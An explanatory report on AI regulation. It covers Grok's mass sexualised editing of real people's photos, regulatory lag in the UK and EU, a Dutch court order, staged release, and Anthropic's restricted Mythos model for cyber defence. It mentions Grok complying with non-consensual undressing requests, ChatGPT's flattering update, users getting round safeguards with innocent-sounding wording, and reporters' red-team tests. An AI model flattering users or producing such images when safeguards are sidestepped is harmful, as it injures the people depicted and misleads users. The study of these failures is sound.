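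Musk later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images." This does not contradict the Center's estimate, which includes children in swimwear. He attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, and the companies similarly told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had circumvented the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked, though some users may have disguised theirs.

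The companies also argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as part of a business. It also said the companies had responded too slowly. All 4.4 million images in the Times's count appeared after the crisis protocol had begun. X could have stopped @Grok from making images for anyone while it worked on a fix, as it did for non-paying users on 8 January. By comparison, OpenAI started to withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update four days after releasing it.

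### What the restrictions changed

From 8 January, only paying subscribers could get images from the @Grok account. Critics called this "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still use the same feature. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well (DW).

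These measures clearly affected public posts. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the @Grok images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, down from about half at the turn of the year. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Nine Reuters journalists tested Grok's private chatbot by giving it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised versions, often stating that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance in samples this small. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time. xAI told the Canadian regulator that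 it had extended its blocks to the website and app on 14 January, so those blocks often failed in the late-January tests.

Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the restrictions (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)).

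X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had cut violations by about half, but it did not give the starting number, so outsiders could not tell how many remained. By June the companies had added more safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove clothing, but the regulator concluded that they had not shown these to be effective. The companies declined to suspend Grok Imagine in the meantime but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, according to the regulator's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

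In April 2026, X launched a photo editor with a different design, placing it in the window where users write their own posts (Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026)). Users can still upload another person's picture, but the design no longer makes every photo on the site available for editing.

### Why the safeguards were missing

xAI was certainly under competitive pressure. Grok had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps, and Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", Siddiqui and colleagues reported. A former employee described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase" (The Decoder). The controversy even coincided with commercial gains. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

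Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for "speed, edginess, and market value". The evidence for edginess is much stronger than the evidence for speed. No one has reported that a launch date cut testing short, as employees did for GPT-4o, and xAI had about eight months to fix the @Grok account's image editing before the surge. The rival chatbots that refused Reuters' requests also come from companies in a hurry to win users.

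xAI differs from other AI companies in deliberately preferring fewer restrictions. It released sexualised chatbot companions and a "spicy" mode for adult content, and by the summer of 2025 it had stopped advising staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output. Shortly before the surge in "digital undressing", Musk told a meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok Imagine, a source told CNN (Gold, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can build a check for children in images, but such checks slow down responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. A company that regards refusals as censorship will be especially reluctant to accept these drawbacks.

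xAI may not have wanted Grok to undress real people. Its published rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, and both companies deny any such intention. A company can allow adult content and still strictly protect real people's photographs, but that protection takes work, and the missing assessments and tiny safety team suggest that xAI did not do enough of it. Neglect is a reasonable explanation for that part of the failure, but it does not explain well why the companies left the tool open to everyone for eleven more days after 28 December, when they knew about the abuse.

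xAI therefore most likely chose to loosen its limits on sexual content and neglected the safeguards that choice required. Competition probably contributed by making a permissive product attractive rather than by rushing the launch. Internal records could change this assessment, and they may emerge from the lawsuit of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026)).

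## Why rules and enforcement arrive after the harm

The European Union's ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the surge of altered photographs on X. X had restricted Grok within weeks of the surge, and a Dutch court had ordered further limits in March. The British and EU regulators that opened investigations in January had still not reached a decision. Similar delays happened long before chatbots existed, and scholars have offered two well-known explanations for them.

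### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can easily steer a technology while it is new but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a version of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, for AI. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they discover a mistake.

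Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote in 2011 about the "pacing problem", which is that technology changes faster than the law. He gave two reasons. Legislators write laws for the technology of the day, so the laws fit later inventions badly. Legislatures, regulators and courts have also become slower to adjust.

Grok's image editing is mostly a case of the pacing problem. It doesn't fit the Collingridge dilemma well, in which nobody can foresee the harm early on and the technology is hard to change later. X's own safety staff had warned managers about the harm, and X was able to cut off non-paying users in a single day. ChatGPT's flattery fits the dilemma better, because OpenAI learned how people were using the chatbot for personal advice only after hundreds of millions had started to do so. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because developers lose most of their control over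 them on the day of release.

### From the first images to the ban

Regulatory lag has six parts. Somebody has to notice the harm, work out which law applies, and investigate. If existing law falls short, legislators have to write a new one, companies get time to prepare for it, and an authority has to enforce it.

The table counts days from 29 December 2025, the editing feature's launch date according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*. The edit button had appeared a few days earlier, however. Ofcom is the UK's communications regulator.

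| Part of the lag | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Ofcom contacted X | 7 |
| Working out which law applies | Ofcom announced that it could not investigate illegal images made on the standalone Grok service | 36 |
| Investigating | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X | 14 |
| | The European Commission opened its own | 28 |
| Legislating | EU negotiators agreed on a ban | 129 |
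| | The EU published the law | 207 |
| Waiting for the law to apply | The ban took effect | 338 |
| Enforcing | Neither regulator had ruled on Grok by early December | 338+ |

The parts can overlap. Ofcom opened its investigation before it had settled how far its powers reached, and EU legislators worked on the ban while the Commission investigated X under an older law.

People noticed the harm quickly because Grok posted the pictures in public. The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, 101 days before the count begins, some of them about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written that summer, according to IT-Online, a technology news site. Harm in private conversations can stay hidden far longer. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning until October 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT.

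Working out which law applied was harder. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled a picture that the @Grok account had posted in a thread, but not how xAI's separate Grok service had created the same picture for one person. It could consider only whether that service needed age checks for pornography. This is an example of Marchant's first reason, since Parliament had designed the Act mainly around people sharing things with other people.

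Other British laws covered some of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, began investigating both X and xAI on the same day as Ofcom's announcement. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, and creating or requesting such an image became a crime three days later.

The European Commission had a similar problem. Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that it had no direct way to act against Grok because the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, was not yet fully in force. It instead used the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and allowed it to investigate X for building Grok into its service.

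Some governments moved much faster by blocking Grok altogether. Indonesia did so on 10 January, day 12, and Malaysia followed a day later, before Ofcom opened its investigation. The Philippines did the same within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards. A block is quick because it requires no finding about what the company did wrong, but it also stops every harmless use of the product.

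### Two investigations, no decisions

Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, called it "vital" that Ofcom finish its investigation of X quickly, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

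On 14 October, day 289, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, such as intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In the latest update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said it was still gathering evidence and planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond in full before making a final decision.

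An open investigation can change a company's behaviour before any ruling. Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, a flaw not directly related to the reports about Grok, and the company fixed it immediately. In May, X also made commitments to Ofcom on hate and terrorist content, and it later met its targets for reviewing reports faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X dealt with that content.

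The Commission's investigation was also unresolved when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. The Commission had opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*. It fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted the company's proposed remedies in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. If the Grok case takes as long to decide as the earlier case took to reach a fine, the decision would come around the start of 2028.

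Even that could be optimistic. The preliminary findings in the earlier case concerned deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising, and researchers' access to data, which outsiders can observe fairly directly. In the Grok case, the Commission has to judge whether X properly assessed and reduced a risk. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements raises a similar question. The Commission opened that case in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

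### A ban in 338 days

The EU wrote the ban quickly by its own standards. The ban took 207 days from the start of the count to publication, while the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. The ban was faster partly because legislators could add it to an existing bill. On 19 November 2025, before the surge of images, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Parliament added the ban to it after the Grok controversy, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

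Heise's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* reports that Parliament backed the ban in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the EU published it on 24 July. Companies then had another 131 days to prepare.

The ban covers more than apps made for undressing people. Companies also may not put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it from creating such content (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). This rule matters for Grok, which has many other uses. The expected measures include training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse (Soares, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026). A company that breaks the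 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An authority has to impose that fine, but when Soares reported in June, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named one to supervise AI products, and most of those authorities were waiting for national laws to give them powers. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that her agency had the skills to enforce the AI Act but not yet the legal power. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed the necessary laws. More may have done so since.

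On the day the EU ban on nudification apps took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission had not finished its guidelines on the ban, and a consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). A day later, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is far too soon to judge a ban, but the figure shows that harm does not stop on the day a law takes effect.

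Slow enforcement also makes penalties less of a deterrent. In the invented game between two AI companies, a shared rule worked only if the expected penalty was above $20 million. A $50 million fine with a 50% chance of detection has an expected cost of $25 million if the company pays at once. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, that falls to $20.7 million when payment comes after two years, and to $18.8 million, below the threshold, after three. Executives who expect to have left by then may discount it much more.

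### Why existing law did not stop the images

Both the EU and the UK already had laws meant to prevent this kind of harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to look for serious risks in its service and reduce them. It also requires a separate risk assessment before X adds a function that would critically affect those risks. The European Commission announced an investigation into several questions, including whether X met this duty for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

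Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should not have left it out of its annual risk reports. In those reports, X also treated protecting minors mostly as checking ages and controlling what minors could see on the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

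This exposes a weakness in the Digital Services Act, under which a platform decides what to assess and can launch a feature without anyone's approval. The Commission can object to the assessment afterwards, but by then people may already be using the feature. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to state clearly which connected services a platform must include in its assessment. That would help with the next annual report, but a company could still assess a feature badly and launch it the same day.

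British law was also in force well before the surge, and had required X to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025. But Ofcom lacked a quick way to stop the harm while it investigated. It can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance.

In an October letter to a House of Lords committee, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), Ofcom's online safety director explained why these orders are slow. Even for an interim order, Ofcom needs about as much evidence of a likely breach as for a full order. It cannot start the process if the breach has ended, even when the company could easily resume it. Griffiths suggested lowering the threshold for interim orders and giving Ofcom a new power, with suitable limits, to require urgent action from a company directly.

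If Ofcom had used such a power on 5 January, the day it first contacted X, and X had complied from the next day, Ofcom would have prevented roughly 800,000 sexualised images. This figure uses the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million images in eleven days and assumes they were spread evenly, at about 270,000 a day. More than two million would still have appeared, even if Ofcom had not waited to hear X's side. The power would not have covered images made on the standalone Grok service, because those fall outside the Act.

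Griffiths also described how hard it is to collect fines. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the cases involved small services based abroad, and Griffiths expected larger firms to be more likely to pay because they tend to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue. The low payment rate is therefore a poor guide to whether X would pay if Ofcom fined it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

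### The same law postponed other duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI brought in one rule and delayed many others. The AI Act places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge who can repay a loan. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, the new dates are these:

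| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products that other EU laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament's stated reason was that the necessary technical standards and support for companies were not ready. The AI Act states duties in general terms, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to turn them into requirements engineers can test. A company that has to comply before the standards exist must guess what a regulator will accept. It might spend heavily on the wrong measures or keep a useful product off the market.

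Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, gave a more commercial reason, which was to cut red tape so that technology companies would start and stay in Europe. The other, Michael McNamara, said it would give companies legal certainty while keeping the structure of the AI Act. Parliament passed the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The delay means people will go another 12 to 16 months without protections that the EU had promised them. The effect can last longer, because the AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their providers change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems. It also rewards companies that did little to prepare, and may lead them to expect another extension as the next deadline approaches.

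These duties could also shorten regulatory lag because they apply before a product causes harm. A woman whose photograph Grok has altered can see the picture, but a job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her unfairly, so a regulator that waits for complaints may wait for years. Checks before sale therefore matter more for high-risk systems, and the harm from postponing them is harder to see.

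The delay to the duties for high-risk systems probably helped the ban pass so quickly. Soares reports that Brussels wanted the bill finished before August 2026, when those duties were originally due to start. A separate bill on nudification would have had no such deadline, so the Omnibus was a useful place to put the ban. But this also meant that members of Parliament had to accept the delay to vote for the ban in the final text.

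### Courts as a second route

A lawsuit can succeed sooner than a regulator or a legislature. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow. It sent the companies a demand letter on 4 February, filed its case on 19 February and had a hearing on 12 March. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March (day 87), 35 days after the filing and 251 days before the EU ban took effect.

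The court prohibited xAI and Grok from making or distributing sexual images in which a person is "partially or wholly stripped naked" without explicit permission, as The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) reports. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as users could use it to make illegal content, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law. Offlimits had relied on existing law: the right to privacy, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act, and Dutch criminal and civil law.

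The case moved fast because Offlimits used summary proceedings, in which a judge decides an urgent matter provisionally without a full trial. Offlimits sought to stop a continuing harm, so the court did not have to assess each victim's damages. Suits for compensation are much slower. More than 15 months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, no court had decided whether the company was liable. His parents have to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, which is far harder than showing that a chatbot still undresses people in images on request.

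A court order also has limits. The penalty is €100,000 a day for each of the three companies, up to €10 million each, a cap that a company would reach after ignoring the order for 100 days. The order's geographic reach is also open to argument. The court protected people in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere, because it does not check where the people in the pictures live. Wired still found non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, which shows that the ruling had not ended the problem worldwide, though it does not prove a breach of the Dutch order.

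Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. Offlimits had lawyers, specialist knowledge and the support of a victims' fund. Most people whose pictures Grok altered have none of these. In legal systems without a quick procedure for urgent cases, they could wait as long for a judge as for a regulator.

### The case for slow law

Legislators who hurry can fail to cover the harm they are responding to, and the nudification ban that Grok prompted may be an example. Parliament describes it as covering images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activities. Many of the pictures in the Grok estimates showed people in bikinis or underwear, which do not obviously fall into either category. The Dutch order, which refers to people who are partly naked, seems to fit those pictures better. The Commission's guidelines may settle whether the ban covers them.

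The experts Soares interviewed raised other problems with the wording. Ideas of what is intimate differ between cultures, and a Muslim woman may experience a fake picture of herself without a hijab as a serious violation even though nothing in it is sexual. The wording also requires victims to be identifiable, which one women's rights advocate thought would make protection harder to get. More time might have produced better answers, though some of these disagreements are about values and would have lasted through years of debate.

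Rules that are too broad also do damage. *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, warns legislators not to endanger open-source AI through overregulation. A volunteer who publishes a small image model cannot monitor how others use it. If the law requires the same safeguards from that volunteer as from xAI, the volunteer may stop publishing, while the operators of nudification sites keep operating from abroad.

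Regulators also have good reasons to take their time. Ofcom argues that a fair process makes its decisions robust enough to "stick". A company that can show it had no proper chance to respond may get a fine overturned in court, and the regulator would then have to start again. Ofcom is also reluctant to block a whole social network because of the effect on freedom of expression.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition or only vigorous enforcement of the laws it had. The Dutch ruling supports relying on existing law, as does the Canadian privacy commissioner's investigation, which reached findings against X and xAI under a law from 2000. But the Canadian regulator could not get the companies to suspend Grok's image tool, and Ofcom's trouble with the standalone service shows that existing law does have some gaps. Old laws work best when legislators wrote them to address a harm,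 as with privacy, rather than a type of service.

None of this justifies leaving a known harm in place during an investigation. Legislators need time to define an offence and engineers need time to write a standard, but a judge or regulator can order a temporary halt and lift it later if the company turns out to be right. The Amsterdam court did roughly that in five weeks. The power Griffiths requested would let Ofcom act without going to court first.

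## Staged release and rollback

A company that releases a product to a small group first, and keeps the means to withdraw it, can limit the damage from a fault long before a court or regulator acts. This works well for some faults but hardly at all for others.

### The procedure

A staged release has four steps:

1. Choose the first group of users.
2. Decide, before anyone gets access, what to measure and which results will stop the rollout.
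3. Widen access gradually, staying at each stage long enough to get useful measurements.
4. Keep the old version ready to run, so that a rollback is quick.

The stopping rule is easy to neglect. Staff who have worked towards a launch for months can usually find a reason to discount one bad result, and a rule they wrote beforehand makes that harder. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT update was in effect a small first stage, but the company had no rule requiring it to stop when its testers had doubts.

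The first group can be a random share of all users or a particular type of user. A random 1% resembles the other 99%, so the failure rate in that group is a good estimate of the rate after a full launch. A random sample works well for finding accidental faults, such as bad medical advice. It offers little protection against a model that helps people commit serious crimes, because a random 1% of a large user base includes criminals too. To reduce that danger, a company can start with users it has reason to trust, such as security researchers. But trusted users ask different questions from everyone else, so finding no failures among bank engineers is weak evidence that a chatbot will respond safely to lonely teenagers.

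### What a 1% stage can catch

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users who each use it once a day, and a fault appears in one use in a million. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million uses for a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once.

| Share of users | Uses per day | Time to reach 3 million uses | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 6 days | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5 million | 14 hours | 5 |
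| 10% | 50 million | 1.4 hours | 50 |
| 100% | 500 million | 9 minutes | 500 |

A 1% stage would probably reveal the fault within a day, with a hundredth of the exposure of a full launch. Staging reduces the harm that builds up while the company reacts, but not the harm needed to reveal the fault, because three million uses produce about three cases at any stage. If staff recognise the problem at the tenth case and need another day to withdraw the product, the 1% stage ends with about 15 cases and the full launch with about 510.

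This arithmetic assumes that somebody recognises every case of the fault. If nobody is looking for it, a longer stage won't help, and if staff notice only one case in 100, they need 300 million uses for the same 95% chance, which takes 60 days at the 1% stage.

Staged releases can also miss harms that develop slowly. If users take three months to become dependent on a chatbot, a two-week stage won't reveal the dependence, even with millions of people in it. One remedy is to launch the new version but keep a small random group of users on the old one for several months, then compare the two groups. The company has to run both versions, and the people on the old one miss any improvements, including safety fixes.

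### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August. The largest came in November, 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

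OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, letting anyone download the weaker versions before the stronger ones. It could pause between versions but could not take one back once people had downloaded it. By November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI also had only partial control over the delay, since two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full-sized model in August.

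### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. It was Anthropic's most capable model yet for coding, and a model that can understand and change complex software can also find weaknesses in it. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared such a model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

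The concern about Mythos was reasonable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, includes this result and reports that Mythos also did best on two academic tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, both of which Anthropic had helped develop. But the announcement was also good publicity, and InfoQ (2026) described an online discussion in which commenters recalled GPT-2 and asked whether the danger was marketing.

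The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

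Defenders had a Mythos-class model to themselves for about nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. The change was abrupt, although the work was evidently well advanced, since Anthropic later said that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

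Three days after that launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. However, it said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases. A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model very quickly, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about what should trigger a withdrawal and had not settled this beforehand.

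Anthropic kept the most sensitive abilities restricted after the public launch. In October, it opened a three-tier programme for verified security professionals and moved Glasswing members into one of the tiers, according to Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

### What the time bought

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot count most of the partners' repairs, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it.

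Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software and publishes a running count of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November, which cover other Claude models as well as Mythos.

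| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the number without one tripled. Not all of the unpatched reports need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and others describe real bugs that maintainers consider harmless. However, a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not track installation.

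The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026) explained in *Glasswing* that 629 flaws had patches, but only 217 of them were marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

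VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time.

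Fixing flaws is slow because people have to confirm that each one is real, write a patch that breaks nothing else and release it. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities and found that the models' patches seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved.

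Organisations fix flaws faster when they own the code in which they find them. Businesses using Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product based on a public model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The head start was therefore most useful to organisations with their own security staff, while volunteer projects spent much of it accumulating a backlog of flaws to fix.

### When a head start helps defenders

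*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a staged release mathematically. An AI company decides how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model before everyone else gets it. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw, or work backwards to it from a shipped patch, and write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

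Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a fixed probability, so a step with probability k takes 1/k weeks on average. The researchers estimated that an attacker with Mythos has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. That makes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for a single flaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model and one week for shipping, gives these averages:

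| Who has Mythos | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both attackers and defenders speeds both up, but it increases the attackers' lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Defenders get ahead only if they alone have it.

These averages leave out the attacker's option to copy from a patch, which the full model includes. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos was 24 weeks, which lowered the attack frequency to 0.27, from 0.34 when the model was released to everyone at once. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates at random, 150 times for each of four upgrades from one AI model to the next. Some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the upgrade, and in 95% for Mythos. Those trials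 used one flaw, for which the median head start was 12 weeks.

The finding that a head start helps defenders is more reliable than the estimate of how long it should be. The success probabilities came from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts, and nobody has measured them directly. The best length also depends on how much delay costs the AI company, and there are no public data on that. The analysis assumes a single defender who gets access on the first day, whereas Glasswing reached about 200 organisations out of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic thinks will need such tools. The analysis also assumes that attackers have only the older AI model until the public release.

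### Whom does restriction hold back?

Commey's model drops that last assumption. Attackers may steal a restricted model, train their own or wait for a rival to publish one. Until they have an adequate substitute, their chance of getting one is the same at every moment. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers succeed at a rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about 12.6 months. Ordinary defenders without early access succeed at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of 17 months.

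After a year of restriction, 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the ordinary defenders. Restriction would then hold back a larger share of the defenders than of the sophisticated attackers it was meant to stop. It would still hold back nearly all opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, so the case for restriction depends heavily on how much harm they would do.

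A head start succeeds, in Commey's terms, if chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate d, attackers find substitutes at rate a and the head start lasts t years, the chance of success is

d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t))

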